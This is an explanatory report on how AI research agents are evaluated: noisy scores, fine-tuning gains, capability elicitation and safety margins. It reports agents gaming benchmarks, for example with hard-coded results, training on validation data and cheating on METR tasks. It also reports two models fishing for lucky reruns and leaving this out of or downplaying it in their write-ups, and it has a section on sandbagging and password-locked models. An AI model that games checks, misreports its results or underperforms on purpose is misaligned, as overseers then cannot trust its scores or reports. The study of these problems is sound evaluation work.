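A visible score can rise without the work getting better, even if the agent doesn't cheat, because luck inflates the highest of several noisy scores. To estimate by how much, suppose the visible score is the true score plus independent noise, and let r again be the correlation between the two. If the true scores of k attempts have standard deviation σ, the visible score of the chosen attempt is too high by an average of

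σ · m_k · (1/r − r),

where m_k is again the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. With an average of 60, a standard deviation of 10, r = 0.8 and sixteen attempts, the agent sees a best score of about 82 for work that is really worth about 74. The more often it looks, the larger the error becomes. Evaluators can avoid reporting the inflated figure by grading on separate data, but the agent may still waste hours chasing noise.

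In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts handled random variation in results better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. The experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Agents can also game a score deliberately, for example by writing a program that returns a good result without training anything. In DeltaML-Bench, agents can request scores while they work. Moukpe and colleagues checked every run for gaming by looking for hard-coded results, saved models that were too small or missing, and training logs with too few steps or no real improvement. They also used a language model to review the full record of each run. The table shows the percentage of runs flagged for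 gaming.

| Model | Modular, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, either limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 0 |

The checks flagged none of the 576 ARG runs, so the gap between scaffolds is far too large to be chance. Its cause is unclear. ARG may keep the model working on real experiments, or its runs may only look cleaner under these checks, whose error rates Moukpe and colleagues did not measure. Claude's rate rose with the longer time limit and GPT-5's did not, so extra time doesn't lead to more gaming in every model. The figures also don't prove that visible scores cause gaming, because agents in both scaffolds could see their scores. Testing that would require hiding the score from half of the runs.

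TasteVal shows that a visible score doesn't always lead to much gaming. An auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 examined every run, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each flagged submission by hand. They found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at max effort. The model under test can't write code in the main experiment, which removes many opportunities to cheat. But even when Opus 4.8 did all the work itself, only one of 48 runs ended with a rule-breaking submission. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful prompts and task design for the low rate of violations. The models are also newer than those in DeltaML-Bench, so comparing the two studies can't show which of these factors matters most.

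Among the invalid submissions that were detected, the most common violation was training on the validation data, at 33%. This makes the visible score almost worthless, because the agent has trained on the data used to compute it. Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach helps against other forms of gaming. In its own benchmark, Bespoke Labs runs the agent and the grading program in separate containers and has another agent inspect the tasks and finished runs for exploits. Separate containers stop an agent from editing the grader, but the agent can still overfit to the scores the grader returns.

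### Which conditions resemble real research?

Internet access is the easiest affordance to justify, as long as the answer isn't online, because researchers have it and agents doing research for a company normally would too. A fixed sum to spend is also realistic, because deciding whether to buy data, run another small experiment or start the main training run is a large part of the job. But FrontierML's $200 is tiny by the standards of AI companies, and one H100 is far below the scale at which they develop models. Agents that do well with so little money and hardware may not know how to run many experiments in parallel or plan a training run they can afford only once.

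Clean feedback is usually the least realistic part of an evaluation. TasteVal's scoring has little noise and typically takes under ten minutes, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn note that researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own imperfect measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their own tasks at 7.5 on average on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study. Their tasks still lack some of the factors they consider most important in frontier research, including unclear signals of progress and the need to coordinate with other agents.

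Some real research comes with a reliable score. An engineer trying to make a training program faster can time it, and one trying to lower a language model's prediction error can measure that error on held-out text. Hiding the score in a test of this kind of work would make the test harder than the job. In other work, such as finding out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, choosing the metric is part of the research, and a test that supplies one leaves that part out. Oracle feedback is rarely realistic in either case, because an open research question has no answer key.

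## What does fine-tuning on research tasks add?

Fine-tuning changes the model, the first argument of S(model, scaffold, budget, environment). A higher score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than one from a larger budget, because the training may have either brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded runs, usually good ones by a stronger model. It minimises

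loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier text),

which makes each recorded token more probable given what came before it. The sum covers the recorded agent's reasoning and commands but leaves out the output of its tools, which the model only has to read.

Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The model attempts tasks itself, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets the weight

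advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If every attempt at a task fails equally badly, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from it.

### Slow grading and fast, weak solutions

Checking the answer to a maths problem takes almost no time, but grading an ML program means waiting for it to train a model. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 196 seconds per execution on 60 MLE-bench competitions. A run with 20 executions would take more than an hour, and GRPO needs several such runs per task for every update.

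Training in parallel helps, but it introduces a bias towards programs that finish quickly. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, explain why. Suppose many copies of an agent work at once and training uses each result as it arrives. In a period T, the number of results from programs of type x is about

n = π(x) · T / Δt,

where π(x) is the chance that the model writes such a program and Δt is how long the program runs. If the model is equally likely to write a one-second program and a 100-second program, training gets 100 results from the fast one for each result from the slow one. On a competition about requests for free pizza, the model ended up writing only simple regressions that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A program that took 115 seconds scored 0.66.

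Yang and colleagues multiply each update by Δt, which cancels the bias. Their agent then found slower but better programs, although its run times still tended to fall during training.

They also give partial credit, because a small model's programs often crash. A program that produces a valid submission gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1. Any other program gets −10, plus 0.1 for each step it completes, such as loading the data or training a model. To track the steps, a frozen copy of the model inserts print statements into the code. The copy is frozen because the model in training could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any.

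### Training on the tested task

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 12 MLE-bench competitions and compared its results with those of larger models in Chan and colleagues' 2024 runs. The trained model beat GPT-4o in the AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB scaffolds on 9 of the 12. The paper also reports that it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and a 100-hour GPT-4o run, all in AIDE, on 8 competitions, but the paper's table shows only 7.

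The small model's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model trained on the same competitions it was tested on. A separate copy trained on each competition, and its reward was its score on that competition's test data, feedback that the prompted agents never had. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU hours per competition. The standard AIDE run had one GPU for 24 hours, not counting the compute used to run the language model.

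The reported score is also the best of 128 attempts after training, as measured by the real grader, whereas AIDE had to choose its submission by validation score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 128 averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, though training probably made the attempts more alike and so reduced this advantage. Yang and colleagues also picked the 12 competitions non-randomly, from those where the untrained model produced at least one valid solution in 128 attempts, because reinforcement learning needs some success to start from.

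The experiment therefore compares two ways of searching for a good program, one of which stores what it learns in the model's weights. The results show that the search that does this can work well with a very small model, but they don't show that Qwen2.5-3B became a better ML engineer than GPT-4o, because nobody tested the trained copies on a new competition.

### Training on small synthetic tasks

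To test for a general improvement, researchers have to train on some tasks and test on others. Zhou and colleagues made this more practical with SandMLE, a method that shrinks the data. It starts from 60 MLE-bench competitions outside the easiest group. Language models reduce each competition to its basic structure, move it to a new subject, and write code that generates data according to a hidden rule with added noise. For example, a competition on identifying animals in photographs became one on classifying road damage in 147 blurred images.

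The resulting 848 training tasks have 50 to 200 samples each, compared with an average of about four million in the original tasks. The average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14. The maximum reward is 1, with 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission and 0.6 divided among beating the median and reaching bronze, silver and gold. The intermediate rewards seem to raise the medal rate, which for the largest model was 27.3% with the full scheme and 13.6% when only formatting and gold counted.

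The table gives medal rates in percent on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, measured with the ReAct scaffold used in training. The supervised models learned from Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the 60 original competitions.

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.6 | 13.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 14 billion | 18.2 | 18.2 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
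| 30 billion | 13.6 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 27.3 |

Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning beats supervised training by 20% to 67% in relative terms, which amounts to one or two more medals across 22 competitions. The gain over the untrained models is one to three medals. The direction is the same for all three model sizes, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Scaffolds that the models had not trained in give a more informative test. The next table gives scores on MLE-Dojo.

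| Model and scaffold | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, MLE-Agent | 9.6 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 37.7 | 27.5 | 37.9 |
| 30 billion, MLE-Agent | 29.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
| 30 billion, AIDE | 26.0 | 28.1 | 28.7 |

Supervised training lowered the score in three of the four rows. In MLE-Agent, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of valid submissions fell from 71% to 18%. Imitating Claude's runs on 60 tasks probably taught it habits that suited only one scaffold. Reinforcement learning caused no such drops, but it barely raised the smaller model's score in AIDE. An evaluator who tested a fine-tuned model in just one scaffold could badly misjudge the effect of the training.

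### What each stage of MLExpert's training added

In *MLExpert*, released in October 2026, Du, Shi and colleagues report much larger gains. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open-weight model, in three stages. They tested the model from each stage three times on the same 22 MLE-bench competitions, with 12 hours and one H200 GPU per competition.

| Stage | Medal rate (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
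| Untrained | 37.9 ± 5.5 | |
| Supervised, general coding and tool use | 47.0 ± 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Supervised, ML and science experiments | 62.1 ± 1.5 | 15.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7 ± 2.6 | 10.6 |

Supervised training accounted for 24.2 of the 34.8 points. Its last stage used 636 runs by two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Du and colleagues removed competitions that overlap with MLE-bench and discarded weak runs. When an agent's submissions got worse after its best one, they cut the recording near the best submission, which kept the agent's earlier recoveries in the training data and left out its later decline.

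The gain from reinforcement learning is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it depended on a new method. Training normally waits for a whole run to finish and gives everything in it the same reward. Du and colleagues instead update the model after individual experiments, giving one reward to everything the model wrote since the previous result. The reward is −1 for a crash the model caused and about 2 for a gold-medal result, with up to 0.2 added or subtracted for a change since the last valid submission.

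Starting from the same supervised model, GRPO reached 56.1% and another standard method reached 60.6%, both below the 62.1% from supervised training alone, though neither drop is statistically clear. GRPO training spent 88% of its time waiting for results, compared with 39% for the new method.

MLExpert's improvement carried over to Claude Code, where the medal rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%. Du and colleagues also tested it on three other kinds of task:

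| Task | Untrained | MLExpert |
|---|---|---|
| Beating published scientific results by more than 10% (NatureBench Lite) | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Improving one part of an algorithm (12 tasks from MLS-Bench-Lite, mean score) | 0.322 | 0.425 |
| Designing a scaffold that helps GPT-4.1 nano solve competition maths (accuracy) | 23.3% | 43.7% |

NatureBench Lite provides the weakest evidence of transfer. The supervised training included runs on 77 tasks based on other papers from the same family of journals, and MLExpert attempted each test task only once. On MLS-Bench-Lite, MLExpert did better on ten of the 12 tasks, but four of them accounted for 87% of the total gain.

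The scaffold-design task is further from the training data. Du and colleagues graded each scaffold on maths problems from years that the agent had not used while designing it. The supervised version of MLExpert designed a scaffold that scored 38.1%, so reinforcement learning added only 5.6 of the 20.4 points. The final version's scaffold also called GPT-4.1 nano 8.4 times per problem, while the supervised version's called it 3.5 times, so part of the 5.6-point gain may come from extra computing. Each version's result comes from a single scaffold, and another attempt might have produced a better or worse one.

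### Models with a known hidden ability

If the untrained Qwen model already had the skills that MLExpert shows, its score of 37.9% was a severe underestimate, but if training taught those skills, the score may have been about right for the original weights. The improvement alone isn't enough to tell which is true. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and that the score can rise with more data in either case.

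Researchers have built models whose hidden abilities they know in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French–English dictionary in a word-translation test, doesn't count.

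They then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others, even when each subject had its own password.

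Recovery was incomplete or failed in several cases:

- With examples from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model did better than that weaker model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it had.
- When explaining faults in code, the model never reached its level with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on some tasks but did poorly on maths when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.
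- Training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

Recovery may have been easy partly because Greenblatt and colleagues added the lock in a short final stage of training. In a toy experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning on a few examples works well for recovering abilities from locked models. Some researchers now add a second lock called circuit breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as training the model's internal representations, and not just its answers, to differ when the password is absent, on the assumption that this makes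 recovery harder.

To study deliberate underperformance, Taylor and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to make locked models, whose abilities were hidden unless a password was given. Training on one correct example of a task was enough to recover the hidden ability on that task. However, the recovery is hard to interpret. One model, Oak, was locked only on a set of hacking challenges. The password raised its score on them by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35, so the training must have done more than remove the lock. Training also sometimes raised the scores of models with no hidden ability by 10 points.

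Whether training on one task improved scores on others also depended on the lock. A model that underperformed on many tasks improved on most of them after training on one, but Oak's score on the hacking challenges didn't improve after training on other tasks. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help in this study either, although Hofstätter and colleagues had some success with it, perhaps because their training data was closer to the test.

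### How to tell revealing from creating

Donoway and colleagues propose that a latent ability should need little data and computing to bring out, while a new one needs more. To measure this, they add up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, when it first comes up, than the finished model predicts new answers:

information absorbed = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples).

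In a hypothetical case, two models start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and both finish at 1 bit after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 1 bit after five examples, so it has absorbed about 5 × 2 = 10 bits. The second improves steadily and absorbs about 1,000 bits. The two models could have matching scores both before and after training, but the first probably only learned which of its existing skills to use.

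The measure depends on the training method, and the argument that it separates the two cases relies on simplified models of learning. Learning the answer format also causes rapid early improvement, which can look as if training has revealed a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. For an ML agent, this would mean separating better results from learning to submit a valid file.

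Learning from a small amount of training data doesn't prove that a model had a latent ability either. In Taylor and colleagues' noughts-and-crosses task, the opponent always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time, because they could repeat its moves. Transfer to unseen tasks would rule out this kind of memorising. But a newly taught skill can also transfer, so transfer alone doesn't show that the ability was there before training. A lack of transfer doesn't show that it was missing, as Oak demonstrates.

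Training can improve a model's average attempt without improving its best, so it is useful to check both. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose research ideas, rewarding it according to experimental results. The average idea improved but the best one didn't, as the model converged on two simple changes to its training code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. In one of its two settings, average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training, but the maximum showed no clear upward trend. The model became more reliable at producing ideas that were already within its reach, which helps its single-attempt score but adds little to pass@k.

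By these criteria, MLExpert's gains seem to be at least partly new ability. Its last supervised stage alone used 636 long runs, about 300 million tokens repeated eight times, whereas one example was often enough to elicit a hidden ability. The gains also carried over to other tasks, so they can't come only from memorised solutions. Some of the improvement may still be elicitation, because a model that learns to keep working and submit valid files can make better use of abilities it already has. Training copies of the same model on one, ten, 100 and all 636 runs would help separate new ability from elicitation. A large improvement from the first few runs would suggest that the model already had the ability, unless those runs had only taught it the right format.

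The gain in SandMLE is harder to classify as reliability or skill. After fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter model made valid submissions in 100% of competitions, up from 68%, and won six medals, up from three. Part of the gain is reliability, but three extra medals are too few to show how much is skill.

The same uncertainty affects evaluators who use fine-tuning to look for hidden research ability. Taylor and colleagues note that good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research. Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative, but it requires a reliable way to judge results and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. If fine-tuning fails to raise a model's score on such tasks, the model may lack the ability, or the training may never have included a good attempt to learn from.

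## Can a test miss abilities that a model already has?

A test can miss an ability because a model that fails with one set-up may succeed with another. To show that the model lacks the ability, an evaluator would have to rule out success with every other prompt, scaffold, budget and round of fine-tuning. A single success is enough to show that the model can do the task, provided it didn't break the rules or use leaked answers.

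The same reasoning applies to scores. Let A be someone who wants to get as much as possible out of a model, such as its developer or a thief with a copy of the weights. C(A) is the highest average score that A could reach on the same tasks:

C(A) = max S(model, scaffold, budget, environment).

The maximum covers every scaffold and budget that A could provide and every fine-tuned version of the model that A could train. The tasks stay the same, because otherwise A could raise the score by making them easier. If A could also copy the evaluator's set-up, then

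measured score ≤ C(A) ≤ measured score + d,

where d is the elicitation gap between the evaluator's set-up and A's best one. An honest test is enough for the left-hand inequality, apart from an allowance for chance. The right-hand one needs a value for d, which the score can't supply. A model that scores 30% may be at its limit or far below it.

Even the lower bound depends on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, outside ML research, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. According to the trade publication R&D World, METR's usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, the length of task the model would complete half the time. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several long tasks.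 METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure keeps the lower bound valid, as long as the evaluator catches every case. But it can also hide an ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the work properly.

### How much effort is enough?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Google DeepMind aims to match the effort of a motivated bad actor when testing a model, including fine-tuning and extra computation. The company needs the resulting score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability and therefore requires no special safeguards.

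Testing a model with too little effort can give badly misleading results. Google DeepMind's researchers cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools, chain-of-thought reasoning and other techniques improved performance by up to 20 times. An evaluator could guard against this by putting in more effort, adjusted for quality, than any likely attacker. The researchers think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, but they leave open how much would be appropriate.

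Identifying a likely attacker doesn't establish how much that attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave one policy 75% for linking elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The reviewers still wanted to know what resources the company assumed those attackers had.

For ML research, the developer itself may well have the most to gain. It can assign engineers to the problem for months, use far more GPUs than an outside evaluator and retrain the model. An evaluator with a few weeks can't match that effort, so d could be much larger for the developer than for a thief.

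### Sorting failures and adding a margin

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR proposed a way to estimate what more elicitation would achieve without doing all of it first. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, reads the failed runs and judges how easily each failure could be fixed. METR distinguishes spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. The table applies its definitions to examples from tests of ML research.

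| Kind of failure | Definition | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | GPT-4o ends a 24-hour MLE-bench run within minutes | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix | An agent plans the right method but can't make it work | Try to improve it on practice tasks, then accept remaining failures on the test |
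| Trade-off | Easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may do harm on others | Long reasoning fills the context window | Fix it during the test, or try on practice tasks and then accept it |

A failure of behaviour should count as spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty may need only an extra line in the prompt, but one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates it has a real problem.

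If new kinds of failure keep appearing, the evaluator can stop improving the agent after dealing with the five most important causes, provided no known spurious failures remain. METR also wants a written explanation for every failed run, so that a third party can check it against the transcript. Evaluators may not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score.

If a failed run is counted as a success, the score is no longer a strict lower bound on the model's ability, because it includes an untested, though possibly sensible, prediction that the model would have succeeded after a small repair.

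Which failures count as real rather than spurious also changes as tools improve. METR's examples of real failures include difficulty fitting everything the agent needs from a long task into its context. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which models play unfamiliar games, OpenAI found that the scaffold deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so part of what might have looked like an inability to learn during a game came from these two settings.

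After sorting the failures, the evaluator adds a safety margin for improvements that nobody has yet made. METR (2024), in a companion protocol, first turns results into a single figure. It groups tasks into levels, where level L contains tasks that take a person between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, from level 0 up to level 6. The agent's success rates on the seven levels add up to its own level, L, which corresponds to a horizon of

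H = 4^L / 60 hours.

In one of METR's examples, the success rates at the seven levels are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. They add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon (H) of about 1.7 hours. If the evaluator thinks that further elicitation could add half a level, the horizon doubles to 3.4 hours, and the evaluator should compare this higher figure with the danger threshold. Elicitation was good enough if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the result.

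The only threshold METR was confident about was a horizon of one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. This doesn't cover a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon is about 11 hours even when cheating counts as failure.

In a case study, METR (2024) measured how post-training and scaffolding changed GPT-4's success rate on 195 agent tasks, only one of which was an ML experiment. Before any post-training, the model succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's post-training had raised this to 30% by the June 2023 version. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight candidate actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

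A margin of 8 points would cover roughly what one outside team could add to GPT-4's score. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible, partly because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's limited service. Two popular open-source scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simple one, so an evaluator who had used either would have needed a larger margin.

### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

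Developers' own training may leave less and less untapped ability for evaluators to find. Reinforcement learning on many agent tasks teaches models to use tools, check their work and keep going, which is much of what a scaffold once had to enforce. It should bring out most of the easily reached ability, at least on tasks and budgets similar to those used in training. METR's GPT-4 results fit this view because OpenAI's training added about three times as many points as METR's own work. GLM 5.2's better results in one continuous session on MLE-bench also fit it.

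The argument is weaker for research without a quick, reliable grade, because reinforcement learning needs one. One could assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as it does on comparable tasks with clear grades, but for open-ended research it is hard to say which tasks are comparable. The argument is also weaker for very large inference budgets, because they may bring out abilities that developers don't train for at such expense.

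Starace's preregistered GAIA study, from outside ML research, tested the related prediction that the scaffold matters less to more capable models. It compared a simple ReAct loop, a scaffold that wrote a plan before carrying it out, and a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, excluding runs affected by the software fault at the provider.

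| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds shrinks steadily from the smallest Claude model to the largest. That pattern doesn't hold on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 scores 56% in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best. But GPT-5.5's scores vary little on either set, so the results don't show that strong models always need a good scaffold.

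The gaps on easier questions may be small partly because the models were already close to full marks. Starace estimates that the planner, actor and rater scaffold increases Opus 4.7's log-odds of success by 1.20 compared with the simple loop. This multiplies its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^1.2, or about 3.3. That would raise a success rate of 50% by 27 points but a rate of 95% by only 3, so a scaffold adds fewer points as models near full marks, even if its effect on the odds stays the same.

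Starace switched off the models' reasoning to control costs. Models trained to reason at length may depend more on the scaffold with reasoning switched off, so the study does not directly test the argument about reinforcement learning.

The closest evidence from ML research is the MARS grid, where replacing AIDE with MARS helped both Gemini models by similar amounts. It multiplied the odds of a medal by about 2.7 for the newer model and 2.5 for the older, so the similarity doesn't depend on the scale used. Two models from one company can't establish a trend, but an evaluator who assumed that the gap was smaller for the newer model would have been wrong. For now, evaluators have to set a margin for ML research by trying several set-ups on the model in question, since an older model's gap is a poor substitute.

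### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would still be a valid lower bound, but it could be far below what the model can do. A margin based on models that were trying to succeed would then be too small. Longer runs and better tools might not raise the score, because a lack of resources would not be the cause.

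Evaluators can train against a habit of failing by fine-tuning the model on good solutions or rewarding it for success. They can also read its reasoning for signs that it intends to fail, and METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought. METR expects success rates to fall from nearly 1 on the easiest tasks towards 0 on the hardest, so frequent failures on easy tasks are another warning sign, although ordinary elicitation problems can produce the same pattern. To check the whole procedure, METR suggests running it on a password-locked model and seeing whether the lock changes the final score.

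Active elicitation also guards against a developer adjusting its model so that it fails a particular test but keeps the underlying ability. The score would be just as misleading, even if the model did not underperform on purpose.

None of these checks can guarantee that a sandbagging model reveals its full ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how fine-tuning could fail to reveal it. A model may work best with strategies that no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human demonstrations would hold it back. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than evaluators have, or a model working on a task may pick up abilities from its context that further training can't reproduce. Redwood Research considers the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question.

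### Tuning to the test

Elicitation can inflate a score if it is tuned on the same tasks used to report that score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good scaffolds, and random variation gives each score a standard error of 4 points. The highest score will overstate the model's ability with that scaffold by about 7.5 points (1.87 standard errors) on average. Rerunning the winning scaffold with new seeds removes this error, but not the advantage of a prompt or tool that happens to suit those particular tasks.

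A score from an over-tuned agent is still valid for the tasks in the test, but it is not a lower bound for new ones. To detect over-tuning, METR compares the agent's scores on the practice tasks with its scores on the test. If the agent does much better on the practice tasks, especially if it also fails in different ways on the test, the evaluator has probably tuned it too closely. METR recommends also testing a less tuned agent, because over-tuning can lower performance on new tasks as well as inflate it on old ones.

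Memorised solutions and faulty graders can also inflate a score, but evaluators could use this as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome successes. METR asks for specific evidence before a task is excluded. An agent may have memorised the answer if it quotes an existing solution at length or scores well despite showing little understanding of the task, but a surprisingly high score alone is not enough evidence. If a task may be faulty, METR allows changes and reruns only if there is a clear bug or the task has become significantly easier for humans.

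### Low scores that survive a large budget

Some low scores probably reflect real limits of current models. The research organisation Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether a model could discover a new ML technique as good as a recent human one it had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, published in October. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

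Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times TasteVal's allowance, to beat a strong existing baseline. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and repeat until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access, so they could not find the SDPO paper.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's did better, achieving 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out gains outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to.

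Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An evaluator who accepted these write-ups would have overestimated both models, even if little effort had gone into elicitation.

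Besides testing a large budget, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper in a separate experiment. It also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, apparently from memory. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. None of the three models matched SDPO's published result, despite having the paper's text or probably having seen it in training.

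These experiments make it unlikely that the models failed only because they had too little computing power or hadn't thought of the idea. They provide less evidence about whether a better scaffold could have helped with the implementation, or whether a prompt to continue would have helped an agent that gave up. InnovationEval also compares the models with a single successful human project. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail and are never published, so a result of 15% of SDPO's gain doesn't show how the models compare with a typical research team on the same task.

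*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar weakness in agents working on two projects based on unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded their work. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. This is weaker evidence of a limit than InnovationEval's results because both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

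Claude Opus 5.5 outscored the human experts on TasteVal, but Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problem, a reliable score and a separate coding agent. Its lead therefore need not contradict these results. InnovationEval also requires the model to find a promising new method and make it work, and Epoch's experiments with the SDPO paper suggest that making it work is a large part of the difficulty. Giving InnovationEval's models TasteVal's separate coding agent would help show whether their low scores come from weak ideas or poor implementation.

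## Why do scores keep rising after a model is released?

A safety margin has to cover improvements that people make after a test. For ML research, the longest public record of such improvements is OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard, where teams have kept submitting new scaffolds, often for models that others had already tested. Each of these entries set a new high for the medal rate.

| Date | Scaffold | Main model | Medal rate (%) |
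|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6 |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4 |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6 |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models | 77.8 |

The leaderboard flags Disarray and the next entry, LoongFlow (62.7%), for using leaked test labels. Without these two entries, the highest score in February was 61.3%, shared by PiEvolve and MLEvolve.

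### Since February 2026

OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of them, files that the agent can read give away answers. An agent that exploited all four, and would otherwise have won no medals in them, would gain 5.3 percentage points (4/75). OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a planned second version of the benchmark, because changing the competitions now would invalidate existing scores.

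The leaderboard seems to have stopped growing. In May, warlockee (2026) submitted a new entry, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, but noted that OpenAI had paused submissions in April. Later results therefore come mostly from papers, which still used the original 75 competitions as recently as November.

| Scaffold | Main model | Hours | Medal rate (%) |
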